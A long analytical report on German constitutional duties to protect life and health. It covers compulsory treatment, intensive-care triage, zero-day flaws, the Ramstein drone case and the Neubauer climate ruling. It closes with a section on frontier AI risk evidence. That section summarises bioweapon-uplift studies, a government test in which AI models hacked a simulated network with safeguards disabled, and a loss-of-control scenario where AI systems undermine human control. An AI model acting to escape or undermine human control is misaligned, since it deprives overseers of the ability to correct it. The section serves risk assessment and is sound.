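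The Federal Constitutional Court held that the state's general duty to protect health becomes a specific duty when people face serious harm and either cannot recognise that they need treatment or cannot act on that knowledge. The state and society "may not simply abandon helpless persons". Parliament must then allow treatment, though it may decide how to regulate it.

The Court set strict conditions because the treatment would override the wishes of the person it was meant to protect. Anyone capable of a free decision may refuse even urgent treatment, which the Court calls the "freedom to be ill". For a patient without that capacity, doctors must first look for earlier statements showing what she would have wanted and try to persuade her. They may use coercion only as a last resort, when the prospects of recovery outweigh the burdens of treatment.

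Existing law excluded patients like this woman from treatment, no matter how serious the illness or how simple the cure. The justices ordered parliament to close the gap without undue delay. Until then, they extended the rule for confined patients to people in hospital but unable to leave.

### Disability and scarce intensive-care beds

During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had not protected people with disabilities against the risk that doctors would give intensive-care beds to other patients if hospitals ran short. A chamber of the court refused an interim order in July 2020 because it saw no specific risk of a shortage at the time. The full First Senate upheld eight of the complaints in its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021).

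The main basis was Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, which forbids discrimination because of disability. The Court held that the state must also protect disabled people against such discrimination by others, though it does not have to regulate every part of their lives. Here they could die as a result of the discrimination and could not protect themselves, so the general mandate to protect them became a specific duty to act.

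No statute regulated who should receive a scarce bed. Doctors relied on non-binding recommendations from the German association for intensive and emergency care. These gave priority to patients with a better chance of surviving treatment. The Court accepted that criterion if it referred only to the acute illness. Life expectancy after recovery must not count, because counting it would disadvantage many people with disabilities.

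The recommendations did not make this limit clear enough. They also counted frailty and other illnesses against a patient. Someone with a muscular disease may be as likely to survive pneumonia as another patient, but a doctor may rate him as frail because he needs help getting dressed. Expert bodies told the Court that medical staff often misjudge the quality of life of people with disabilities, and that time pressure and unconscious stereotypes can affect their decisions.

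The complainants had to show only a real risk that a doctor would turn them away, not that one already had. The court examined the existing rules against discrimination, including the doctors' professional oath, and found that they were too vague or merely repeated the constitutional ban. The court ordered parliament to act as soon as possible but let it choose the means, such as setting criteria for allocation, requiring a second doctor to take part in the decision, or improving training.

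Parliament responded in late 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and several doctors had to agree on the decision. They could not take a bed from a patient who still needed it and give it to someone with better prospects.

Doctors complained that these rules, which the Court's 2021 order had prompted, violated their professional freedom, a defensive right. On 23 September 2025 the Court declared the rules void, holding that the federation had no power to regulate the allocation of treatment in this way. The Court did not withdraw the duty it had recognised in 2021, but people with disabilities lost the federal protection they had won, and responsibility now lies largely with the states.

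### Undisclosed software flaws

Six months before the triage ruling, the same eight justices dismissed a complaint about zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. The police in Baden-Württemberg could use such flaws to enter a suspect's device and intercept communications. The complainants argued that this gave the police a reason to keep flaws secret, and that criminals could then find the same flaws and attack anyone who used the software.

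The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the state had a specific duty to protect users. The flaws could cause great damage, users could not defend themselves against them, and the authorities knew about them when the developers did not. The Court said the legal framework should require the police, whenever they learn of an unknown flaw, to assess how likely others are to discover it and how useful it is for surveillance. They should have to report it to the developer unless the interest in keeping it open outweighs the risk.

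The Court still found the complaint inadmissible, because the complainants had not explained why existing law failed to provide such a framework. They should have discussed a clause in the police act on protecting surveillance methods against misuse, the rules on data protection assessments, the state's new cybersecurity act, and an agreement on reporting security incidents. Some of these provisions came into force after the complaint was filed, but the Court expected the complainants to update their arguments. It also held that they should first have asked the administrative courts to interpret the provisions.

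The Court's concern is reasonable, because a provision that looks irrelevant may turn out to give the protection that a complainant says is missing, and judges should know this before they find parliament in breach. But the complainant's burden grows with the number of scattered provisions that might apply, so a confused legal situation can be harder to challenge than a clear refusal to protect people.

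Wischmeyer and Friedl report that the Court confirmed the duty in four further decisions between 2022 and 2025, and that each time the complaints failed on this point for similar reasons. In July 2026 Germany still had no statute on handling unknown flaws. The two lawyers examined the provisions the Court had listed and concluded that these probably do not meet its requirements. Their client opposes secret stockpiling, but readers can easily check their argument against the statutes. The security authorities say they have internal procedures, which outsiders cannot check in the same way.

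### Drone strikes and people abroad

The Ramstein case concerned whether Germany must protect people outside its territory from another state. In August 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed a cleric from the bin Ali Jaber family. ECCHR, the human rights organisation that supported the family, reports in *No responsibility, no consequences* that the United States needed data connections through its air base at Ramstein in Germany to control its drones over Yemen in real time. Members of the family sued the German government in 2014.

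The higher administrative court in Münster ruled in 2019 that Germany had to do more to ensure that the United States complied with international law when it used the base. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision in 2020. According to Rešlová's summary of the two rulings in *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*, it considered the government's diplomatic steps sufficient. Two members of the family then turned to the Constitutional Court.

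On 15 July 2025 the Second Senate rejected their complaint (2 BvR 508/21), but it recognised a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of war in cases with a foreign element. According to the Court's headnotes, reproduced in Becker and Augustin's *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, this mandate can become a specific duty under Article 2(2) only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the applicable international law.

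The Court did not find a serious danger of systematic violations. It gave particular weight to the German government's view of the law, as long as that view was tenable. The complainants therefore had to overcome both the government's latitude in foreign policy and the usual deference on protective measures. The result was mixed, and the headline of DW's *US drone war* (2025) described Berlin as "not absolved of all responsibility".

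The judgment matters for its principle, a possible duty towards people abroad. *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) says the Court recognised this for the first time but criticises it for missing the chance to let judges enforce the duty properly. The criticism is persuasive on questions of law, because judges are trained to interpret international law themselves, though they may have to rely on engineers to assess a reactor. The better argument for restraint is that a German court cannot direct the American armed forces and can only tell its own government how to negotiate with an ally.

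### What the successful claims share

To win, a claimant must prove that the state breached its duty to protect. A threat to life and people's inability to protect themselves help to establish a specific duty, but they do not explain why some claimants win. Chemical weapons and drone strikes can kill as surely as a shortage of intensive-care beds, yet of these three complaints only the one about intensive care succeeded. The Court also accepted that users of insecure software could not protect themselves, and their complaint still failed.

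In the 2016 and triage cases, the Court could identify a particular group and a particular gap in the law. Patients who could not leave hospital had no access to necessary compulsory treatment, and no effective rule protected people with disabilities when doctors allocated scarce beds. The Court could order parliament to close these gaps without deciding exactly how much protection was enough. The residents near Düsseldorf airport, by contrast, already had some protection and wanted more. To help them, the Court would have had to decide how much noise people must tolerate.

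Whether the Court finds too little protection depends largely on how broadly it describes the problem. Germany had plenty of law against discrimination in 2021, but the justices asked whether it worked specifically when intensive care was in short supply. In the software case, they required the complainants to show that none of several general provisions could be interpreted as specifying what the police should do with an unknown flaw. They could instead have asked whether any provision specified this clearly.

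A challenge also has a better chance if others have already clarified the law and the facts. In the 2016 case, the Federal Court of Justice had established that the Civil Code did not allow doctors to treat the woman. In the triage case, medical and disability organisations confirmed that there were no binding standards and described the risk of discrimination. Politicians brought the 1993 case, and they could have the abortion law reviewed without showing that it endangered them personally. Of the three successful challenges, only the triage case began as a constitutional complaint by people at risk.

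The successful cases since 1993 therefore offer little guidance on a scheme that works, but not well enough. A claimant challenging such a scheme has to show that it falls "significantly short" of its goal, and the court did not explain in either the 2016 order or the triage order how large the shortfall must be.

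## What did Neubauer change, and what did it leave as it was?

On 24 March 2021 the First Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court held unanimously that Germany's climate law violated fundamental rights (1 BvR 2656/18 and others). The complainants won because the law allowed Germany to use up so much of its remaining carbon budget by 2030 that it endangered their freedom afterwards. The case is named after one of them, the climate activist Luisa Neubauer. The court did not find a breach of the duty to protect life and health, and the text of the decision gives only limited support to the common reading of Neubauer as a tightening of that duty.

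### The Climate Change Act and the complaints

The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 adopted the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C, above pre-industrial levels. It also aimed for greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050, meaning that Germany would emit no more greenhouse gas than it removed. The Act required emissions in 2030 to be at least 55 per cent lower than in 1990 and set annual emission amounts for each sector of the economy until then. For later years, it only required the government to set further amounts by ordinance in 2025.

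The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) deals with four complaints together. Eleven individuals and two environmental associations brought the first before the Act existed. The others came from ten minors in Germany, nine people living on German islands or near the coast, and fifteen people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

The complainants relied mainly on the duty to protect life and health under Article 2(2) and a parallel duty to protect property under Article 14(1). They argued that Germany had to aim to limit warming to 1.5°C and that the Act allowed too many emissions to meet that target. Only the first complaint expressly connected later emission cuts with freedom in general. The Court still examined this point in all the proceedings, because it reviews every fundamental right that bears on the subject of a complaint.

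### Why the duty-to-protect claim failed

The Court dealt with the duty to protect in paragraphs 143 to 181. It accepted that the duty covers the risks of climate change, such as heat waves and floods. The state must help limit global warming. It must also take what the Court calls adaptation measures, which reduce the harm from warming it cannot prevent.

In paragraph 152 the Court repeated its usual test for a breach and cited its 2016 order on compulsory treatment. It then explained what kind of climate policy would fail that test.

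| Part of the test | What would fail | Why the Act passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manifestly unsuitable measures | Cutting emissions without aiming for climate neutrality | The Act aimed for neutrality by 2050 and limited emissions on the way |
| Completely inadequate measures | Letting climate change run its course and relying on adaptation alone | The Act and other laws limit emissions |
| Measures significantly short of the goal | The Court gave no example | Parliament could assume that the Paris goal and adaptation together would protect health sufficiently |

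Most of the dispute concerned the last row. The complainants first attacked the Paris goal itself, relying on a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In it, the IPCC revised its assessment of the risk of crossing tipping points, beyond which parts of the Earth system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, may change irreversibly. It now rated this risk as moderate at 1°C of warming instead of 1.6°C, and as high at 2.5°C instead of 4°C.

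The Court agreed that a limit of 1.5°C would create a margin of safety. But it held that science alone cannot determine how much warming a society should accept, because that requires a value judgement. Because the IPCC's figures were uncertain, parliament had considerable leeway.

The complainants also argued that the 55 per cent target was too weak even for the Paris goal. The Court thought they might be right, since the government had chosen that figure in 2010, when it was probably aiming only for 2°C. It still found no breach, because it was not evident that adaptation would fail to keep the health effects of 2°C of warming in Germany within constitutional limits. The Court mentioned fresh-air corridors for cities and open land along rivers as possible measures.

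Two studies predicted that existing policies would cut emissions by only 51 or 52.2 per cent by 2030. The Court said that Germany still had time to make up the shortfall.

The Court rejected the claim of the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal without deciding whether Germany owed them protection. If Germany did, the Court would apply only the first two parts of the test. The third part, whether a policy falls significantly short, depends on both emission cuts and adaptation, and Germany cannot build flood defences in another country. This reasoning is awkward because people in poorer countries may be less able to adapt, yet the Court used its inability to assess adaptation there as a reason for a weaker test.

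### How the carbon budget works

The carbon dioxide that people emit warms the planet roughly in proportion to the total emitted over time. A temperature limit therefore implies a maximum amount that the world can still emit, called the remaining carbon budget. The IPCC estimated that the budget from 2018 was 420 billion tonnes for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C, and 1,170 billion tonnes for the same chance of staying within 2°C.

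The German Advisory Council on the Environment, which advises the federal government, calculated Germany's share of the global carbon budget. It took the budget that gave a 67 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C and divided it among countries by population. Germany had 1.1 per cent of the world's people, so its share was 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020.

The Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases from 2020 to 2030, and carbon dioxide made up around 88 per cent of Germany's emissions:

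7 × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, leaving 6.7 − 6.2 ≈ 0.5 gigatonnes.

The Court wrote that less than one gigatonne would remain, and that at the emission levels expected for 2031 it would barely last another year. The Act allowed an average of about 0.56 gigatonnes a year until 2030. If the remaining 0.5 gigatonnes had to last from 2031 to 2050, people could emit only about 0.025 gigatonnes a year, less than a twentieth as much.

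These figures are very uncertain. According to the IPCC, uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower the global budget by 400 gigatonnes. At a share of 1.1 per cent, that would change Germany's budget by 4.4 gigatonnes, about two thirds of its 6.7 gigatonnes. The 1.1 per cent share is also open to dispute. Germany produced just under 2 per cent of global emissions, and a share based on that figure would have been much larger. The Court accepted the Advisory Council's method as sound but refused to treat 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact legal limit.

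### Why the complainants won on freedom

Nearly everything people do, including heating a flat, driving to work and making steel, causes some emissions. The Basic Law protects these activities as exercises of freedom. But Article 20a, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, does not allow climate change to continue without limit. As the carbon budget runs out, the state must restrict these activities more and more severely.

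The Court concluded that a law permitting emissions today partly determines which restrictions the constitution will require later. It called this an "advance interference-like effect" (*eingriffsähnliche Vorwirkung*) on freedom. The effect is largely irreversible, because nobody knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale. The complainants could therefore challenge the law before the restrictions arrived.

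Parliament had to justify this effect much as it would justify a direct restriction. The Act had to comply with Article 20a and be proportionate. The Court found no breach of Article 20a but held that the Act was disproportionate. One generation may not use a large part of the carbon budget while making few of the emission cuts if this leaves later generations to make drastic ones. Nobody could establish that the burden after 2030 would be unreasonable, but the risk was serious enough to require precautions. Parliament had to plan the later cuts early and in enough detail for people to develop alternatives in time.

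A 15-year-old girl could have argued under the duty to protect that heat waves in 2050 would damage her health. The state could answer that it was reducing emissions and would also adapt cities to the heat. Under the freedom argument, she could object that the state would have to restrict her travel and heating in the 2030s because it had let others use up the emissions budget, and adapting cities would not answer that objection. The state's own law also causes this problem, so the Court was not limited to the lenient test for a duty to protect.

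Kalkar held in 1978 that if a statute accepts a risk of serious harm to fundamental rights, parliament may have to design it so that the risk stays as low as possible. In Neubauer, in 2021, the Court relied on that ruling and applied the idea to future freedom. But it departed from Kalkar on the role of the executive. In Kalkar it had praised open statutory terms because officials could adapt safety requirements to new knowledge. In Neubauer it insisted that parliament itself determine the size of the emission amounts or set detailed criteria for them, because only legislation would ensure a proper public debate.

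The Court's remedy was fairly modest. It left the 2030 target in force and gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to regulate the period after 2030. According to the Court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), it was already doubtful whether a first plan in 2025 would leave enough time. The government and parliament went further than the order required. An amendment in August 2021 raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, added a target of 88 per cent for 2040, and brought neutrality forward to 2045.

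### Article 20a and the special duty of care

Article 20a, part of the Basic Law since 1994, protects the environment partly for future generations. It gives no individual rights, because its drafters decided against a fundamental right to a protected environment. Some lawyers had regarded it as little more than a statement of purpose, but in 2021 the Court confirmed that judges can enforce it against parliament.

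The Court justified reviewing parliament's compliance with Article 20a on the grounds that elections encourage politicians to think short term and that people not yet born cannot vote. If parliament alone could decide what Article 20a demands, the article would not constrain it. But the Court took the temperature limit from parliament's own law. It treated the Paris goal in the Climate Change Act as parliament's specification of Article 20a and held parliament to it. Climate protection does not automatically outweigh other interests, but its weight increases as climate change gets worse.

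The special duty of care appears in headnote 2(b) of the order and in paragraph 229. The Court took the phrase from its 2010 judgment on genetic engineering, where it had used it to justify restrictions that parliament wanted. In Neubauer, the Court used it to limit what parliament may permit. When science is uncertain about causal relationships that matter for the environment, the duty requires parliament to take account of even mere indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible, if they are sufficiently reliable.

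This is a lower threshold than in the 2002 order on mobile phone masts, under which the Basic Law required stricter limits only if the complainant had reliable evidence of harm. The main difficulty for a claimant is meeting the requirement of reliability. The Court considered the IPCC's estimates reliable because the panel evaluates research extensively, follows a quality assurance process and states its uncertainties openly. It did not decide whether a single well-argued study, or a warning from experts without a comparable process, would be enough.

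The Court found that parliament had complied with the duty. The Act would use up most of the 6.7 gigatonnes by 2030 but not exceed them, and the figures were too uncertain for the Court to object. A legislator can therefore satisfy the duty to "take account of" a warning and still come very close to the limit it implies.

The Court also held that Article 20a contains no separate duty to investigate the facts or state reasons, at least in this type of case, although its 1993 abortion judgment had required parliament to investigate carefully. The 2021 approach avoids striking down a good law because of a poor parliamentary record, but it makes a breach of the duty of care harder to prove. Complainants have to show that the law itself fails to account for a warning, even if parliament never discussed it.

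No one can lodge a complaint based on Article 20a alone. A fundamental right of their own must also be at stake, which in Neubauer was freedom. A law that interferes with such a right must comply with Article 20a to be justified, so the Court examined the special duty of care under that article.

### Future generations, standing and action abroad

In paragraph 146 the Court held that the duty to protect life can include future generations, especially where a process is irreversible. Benda had cautiously suggested something similar about nuclear waste forty years earlier. The duty to future generations is objective, so it binds the state but gives unborn people no rights that someone could assert for them in a constitutional complaint. A government or a large minority of the Bundestag could still challenge a statute on their behalf.

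The complainants in Neubauer relied on their own rights. The Court rejected the objection that their case was an inadmissible lawsuit on behalf of the public because climate change affects everybody. A person has standing if a law affects their own rights, even if it affects millions of others in the same way (paragraph 110). This rule was not entirely new, since the Court cited earlier chamber orders for it, but a senate had now confirmed it for a threat to a whole population. The two environmental associations had no standing, because German law does not let them bring constitutional complaints as "advocates of nature".

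The government could not defend the Act by pointing out that Germany cannot stop global warming alone. Under both Article 2(2) and Article 20a, the state must seek international solutions through negotiations, treaties and organisations (paragraphs 149 and 199 to 204). It must also act at home, even without an international agreement. The Court reasoned that international cooperation depends on trust, and that a country that refuses to cut its emissions because others might not gives them a reason to refuse as well.

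This argument is strong for climate change, because each tonne of greenhouse gas contributes to warming wherever it comes from. But the argument does not determine Germany's fair share, and the Court acknowledged that Article 20a gives no exact method for calculating that share.

### Did Neubauer tighten the duty to protect?

People who think it did can point to the first two rows of the table above. Before 2021, a state could nearly always satisfy the test by showing that it had done something. In Neubauer, the Court described two policies that would fail it: emission cuts that do not lead to neutrality, and adaptation without emission cuts. A protective measure must therefore be capable in principle of stopping a danger that would otherwise keep growing. A future complainant could use this requirement to challenge a law that slows such a danger without ever containing it.

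In paragraph 114 of Neubauer, the senate also cited the 2010 chamber order on the collider for the proposition that fundamental rights require protection against environmental destruction of "catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". This gives the 2010 order more weight, because a full senate has now approved part of its language. But the senate did not repeat the requirement that science practically exclude such a disaster, or the duty to refrain from an activity that might cause one. It found that Germany had met its obligations because the existing framework still made it possible to prevent catastrophic conditions, to the extent that Germany could contribute to that.

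The arguments that Neubauer left the duty to protect life unchanged are stronger. The Court presented its test as established case law and kept its wording. It left parliament the usual latitude on the temperature goal, the path to 2030 and the individual measures. The headnote on the special duty of care refers to Article 20a and does not mention the right to life. The Court also explained why the two provisions can lead to different results. Protecting the climate may require steps that protecting human health alone would not, because people can partly adapt to a warmer climate, while animals and ecosystems may be unable to.

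The special duty of care might still influence Article 2(2) indirectly. The Court had already said in Kalkar that the state must make every effort to recognise dangers early, and it would be strange if reliable signs of mass death counted for less than reliable signs of environmental damage. A lawyer can fairly argue this in a new case, but the Court could have applied the special duty of care to life and health in Neubauer and did not.

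A paper on climate legislation by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), treats the order in much the same way. It begins with parliament's general latitude and then discusses the special duty of care, the duty to improve laws and the ban on backsliding as specific limits in climate policy. Recent complainants also seem to think freedom is the better argument. A 2024 complaint published by Greenpeace puts future freedom first and uses the duty to protect only as a supplement.

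Neubauer therefore expanded what the duty covers and excluded some clearly ineffective policies, but it left the general standard under Article 2(2) unchanged.

### Too much judicial power or too little?

The decision surprised many German legal scholars, partly because its argument is so complicated. Some critics thought the judges had taken over a political decision. The federal government had argued during the proceedings that the IPCC's figures were too uncertain to support conclusions about the budget, but the Court still relied on them to demand a longer plan.

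To find that the Act violated Article 20a, the Court would have had to know that the permitted emissions exceeded the budget, and the evidence was too imprecise for that. To require precautions for future freedom, it only had to find that the budget might run out soon after 2030. The distinction is reasonable, because there can still be good reason to plan the use of a budget whose exact size is unknown.

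Critics have a stronger point about the Paris goal, which the Court turned from a sentence in an ordinary statute into a constitutional standard. Parliament can change the goal, but it must do so openly, and it must justify any weaker goal unless new research shows that warming is less harmful than scientists now fear. Parliament can therefore strengthen the goal more easily than weaken it. The Court could reply that Article 20a would otherwise have little practical effect, since parliament could avoid any breach by redefining the goal.

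Another objection is that almost any law may restrict somebody's future freedom, but the Court's argument would not extend easily to ordinary spending decisions. Today's public debt, for instance, may lead to higher taxes or lower pensions, but a later parliament can usually decide how to deal with it, and the constitution does not require one particular tax increase. A later parliament cannot recover carbon dioxide that people have already emitted, and the constitution requires tighter restrictions as the carbon budget runs out. The Court's argument depends on the combination of these two conditions.

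Other critics think the Court deferred too much, and its treatment of adaptation supports them. The Court relied largely on the government's own strategies and progress reports in finding that adaptation could protect people's health in Germany. It did not require the government to show that anyone would build the fresh-air corridors or restore the flood plains. The Court asked only whether the state had evidently failed, so a lack of evidence favoured the state.

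The same Act protected people's lives sufficiently but endangered their freedom to drive and heat their homes, which can also look perverse. This is partly because the state's role differs in the two claims. Adaptation may protect people against some of the harm from warming, but it cannot restore a carbon budget that others have used up. In practice, the freedom argument also protects the climate, because it pushes parliament to begin the transition earlier.

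On its own, however, the freedom claim would lose its basis if parliament abandoned climate neutrality, because nobody would then face strict emission limits later. Article 20a prevents this, as does the Court's finding that a policy without neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable to protect life and health. The duty to protect therefore still supports the freedom claim, even though the claim based on that duty failed.

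### Limits from later chamber orders

In January 2022 a chamber of the First Senate refused to admit complaints by young people who argued that their German states had weak climate laws or none (1 BvR 1565/21 and others). The chamber held that the freedom argument applies only if the legislature being challenged is using up a limited amount of permitted emissions. Neither the Basic Law nor federal legislation gave each state its own carbon budget, so nobody could say that a state had exceeded one. The states remain bound by Article 20a, but that alone does not give an individual the right to bring a constitutional complaint.

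The chamber applied Neubauer's reasoning consistently, but the result makes responsibility harder to enforce in a federal system, because residents can challenge only the national emissions total, even when a state delays action on matters within its own powers.

In December 2022 another chamber order rejected a complaint about the lack of a general speed limit on motorways, because the complainants had not explained in enough detail how the existing transport rules would lead to severe restrictions on their freedom later. The freedom argument works best against a law that sets the total amount of emissions, and much less well against the lack of a single measure.

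People who want to challenge the government's climate programmes must also go to the administrative courts first. In October 2023 the government adopted a programme of measures under the Climate Change Act, and several people challenged it directly before the Bundesverfassungsgericht. The court refused to admit their complaint on 12 February 2025 because they had not gone to the administrative courts (*Nichtannahmebeschluss*, 2025).

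### The judgment against Switzerland

On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, a case brought by an association of older Swiss women and four of its members. By sixteen votes to one, it found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The court held that this right includes effective state protection from serious effects of climate change on life, health and well-being. It also found a violation of the right of access to a court, because Swiss courts had not seriously examined the association's claim.

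The Strasbourg court held that states have little discretion over whether to commit themselves to fighting climate change and set the necessary targets, but wide discretion over which measures to use. A state must quantify its remaining emissions through a carbon budget or a similar method, set interim targets, show that it is meeting them and keep them up to date. Switzerland had critical gaps in its legislation and had missed earlier targets.

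The European Court of Human Rights applied a stricter test in KlimaSeniorinnen than the German test for a duty to protect, since the lack of a quantified plan was an important part of the violation. In Neubauer, the Federal Constitutional Court had written that, as far as it could see, the European Convention on Human Rights offered no wider protection than Article 2(2) of the Basic Law. That statement is now open to question. German courts use Strasbourg's case law when they interpret fundamental rights, although the Convention itself ranks only as a federal statute.

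The practical effect may still be limited. Germany already had a climate act that set a goal of climate neutrality and specified emission amounts, so a complainant cannot simply apply the findings against Switzerland to Germany.

The European court's rules on standing are almost the reverse of those in Neubauer, where the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the individuals and turned away the associations. The European court allowed the association to bring the case but rejected the four women's individual complaints because they had not shown that climate change affected them with the required intensity. Two German associations soon claimed standing in a complaint published by Germanwatch, an environmental and development organisation. They argue that a refusal might violate their right of access to a court under the Convention.

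### The complaints of 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 an amendment to the Climate Change Act kept the overall targets but weakened the controls on individual sectors. Previously, a ministry had to propose an emergency programme if its sector, such as transport, exceeded its annual emissions limit. The government now looks at total emissions over several years and has to correct its course only if official projections show an excess in two consecutive years. Supporters wanted to let the government cut emissions wherever that was cheapest. The complainants fear that it will postpone difficult cuts in transport and buildings until little time is left.

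Several groups filed complaints with the Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. The complaint by the environmental organisation Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2024) has chapters on the Strasbourg judgment and on smaller carbon budgets. Another complaint, lodged on 13 September 2024, had more than 54,000 complainants. Neubauer and others from the 2021 case also filed a new complaint, with Greenpeace and Germanwatch as co-complainants. According to their lawyers' summary, published by Germanwatch, they want a quick decision but did not file a formal urgent application.

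The Court asked experts for their views. In November 2025 the Expertenrat für Klimafragen (2025), the independent council that reviews Germany's climate policy, submitted a statement on four of the complaints. It said that the complaints had largely represented its earlier assessments correctly. On 31 March 2025 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht had already suspended a case about an emergency programme under the old Act until the Constitutional Court decides (*Antrag auf Beschluss eines Sofortprogramms gemäß Bundes-Klimaschutzgesetz*, 2025).

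The scientific estimates have become less favourable to the state since 2021. According to new calculations by the Advisory Council on the Environment, quoted in a March 2026 brief by Germanwatch (2026), Germany has already used up its share of the carbon budget for a 50 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C. Its share for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.75°C would run out in 2033, twelve years before the target date for neutrality, even if the country began to reduce emissions in a straight line now.

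In 2021 the Court found no breach of the special duty of care, partly because the Act would exhaust the carbon budget without exceeding it. The complainants can now argue that the current targets would exceed it by a wide margin. The state can still answer that the calculations are uncertain and that a limit slightly above 1.75°C might also be "well below 2°C". But that answer weakens each time new estimates reduce the budget, because the Court required parliament to keep environmental law in line with scientific findings.

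Parliament also amended the Basic Law in 2025, adding Article 143h, which mentions the goal of climate neutrality in connection with public investment. In a June 2025 brief published by the solar energy association SFV (2025), complainants' lawyers warned that the article could cause misunderstandings in the pending case. The article may help the complainants show that neutrality has constitutional importance, but the state could also use it to argue that it has already committed itself sufficiently.

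Two new complaints in late 2026 concern specific laws. Kirchner (2026), in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*, reports that Deutsche Umwelthilfe and four young tenants are challenging a buildings law that came into force in July. The law removed the requirement that new heating systems use at least 65 per cent renewable energy, so owners can still install oil and gas boilers, even in new buildings.

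The environmental association BUND and several individuals, including three schoolchildren aged 12 to 15, announced a wider complaint on 30 November. According to *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz* (Jendrischik, 2026), it challenges the same buildings law, a law that allows most industries to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground, and a law that supports new power stations that do not have to be climate neutral until 2045. BUND argues that these laws implicitly permit the use of oil and gas beyond 2045. One of its lawyers, Franziska Heß, says the complaint aims to show how backing away from the fossil fuel phase-out affects an individual's freedom.

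Both complaints will have to overcome a part of Neubauer that favours the government. The Court held that missing the 2030 target would not in itself violate the constitution, and it tolerated weak measures as long as parliament could still correct them. It said parliament must justify a move to weaker climate goals, but it did not decide whether this applies to weaker measures under an unchanged goal. The complainants' best argument is that a boiler or power station built in 2027 may run for decades, so parliament cannot easily correct the decision later.

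The 2024 complaints were still pending in March 2026, and Jendrischik's report of 30 November mentions no ruling on them. For now, the 2021 order is the leading decision on climate change and the duty to protect.

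## What evidence on frontier AI risk could a German court rely on?

By the end of 2026, a German court could rely on strong evidence that frontier AI models have dangerous capabilities, and on several expert accounts of how these might lead to mass deaths, but it would have no measured probability of how likely this is. Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from almost zero to near certainty, and they reflect personal judgement because no such disaster has ever happened.

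A test in which a model breaks into a computer network proves only that the model can do so. Anyone who argues that this ability could cause mass death has to explain the steps in between, and to estimate the probability they need past cases to count or a way to calculate it.

### Dangerous capabilities

The broadest review of the research is the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), part of a series that began after governments met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 100 experts guided the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including Germany, nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had full discretion over the content, which does not necessarily represent any government's view. The report is hard to dismiss as the work of one camp, because its senior advisers included both Geoffrey Hinton, who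 warns that AI might wipe out humanity, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic whose co-author Sayash Kapoor belonged to the writing group. The report's main weakness is that it covers only evidence published before December 2025.

On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, though they had not found that a novice could succeed.

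Researchers test whether AI models help people make biological weapons with uplift studies, which compare people who can use a model with people who have only the internet. One recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks resembling steps towards a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. Researchers cannot easily run the decisive experiment, because trying to make a real weapon could violate the Biological Weapons Convention. They use harmless substitutes instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

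The evidence on hacking is more direct. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. Zero Energy was the institute's hardest test so far, with stronger security controls than the network used in April and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

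The test was artificial in several respects. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version would face obstacles that the test left out. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, one of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

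### From a capability to mass death

A pandemic is the easiest of the feared disasters to explain, because everyone accepts that a pathogen can kill millions of people. The uncertain step is whether AI would enable people to make one when they otherwise could not. Some experts think that the need for equipment, regulated materials and practical skill would still stop most novices. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have used a biological AI model to design a significantly modified virus from scratch. That virus infects only bacteria, but the experiment makes it harder to argue that AI can merely repeat what is already on the internet.

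A cyberattack would take more steps to kill many people. The attacker would need to reach systems that lives depend on, such as hospitals or the power grid, and disable them long enough for people to die. AI also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses, and the *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

The longest and most disputed chain of events leads to a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use this term for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, they write, a system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it has the opportunity.

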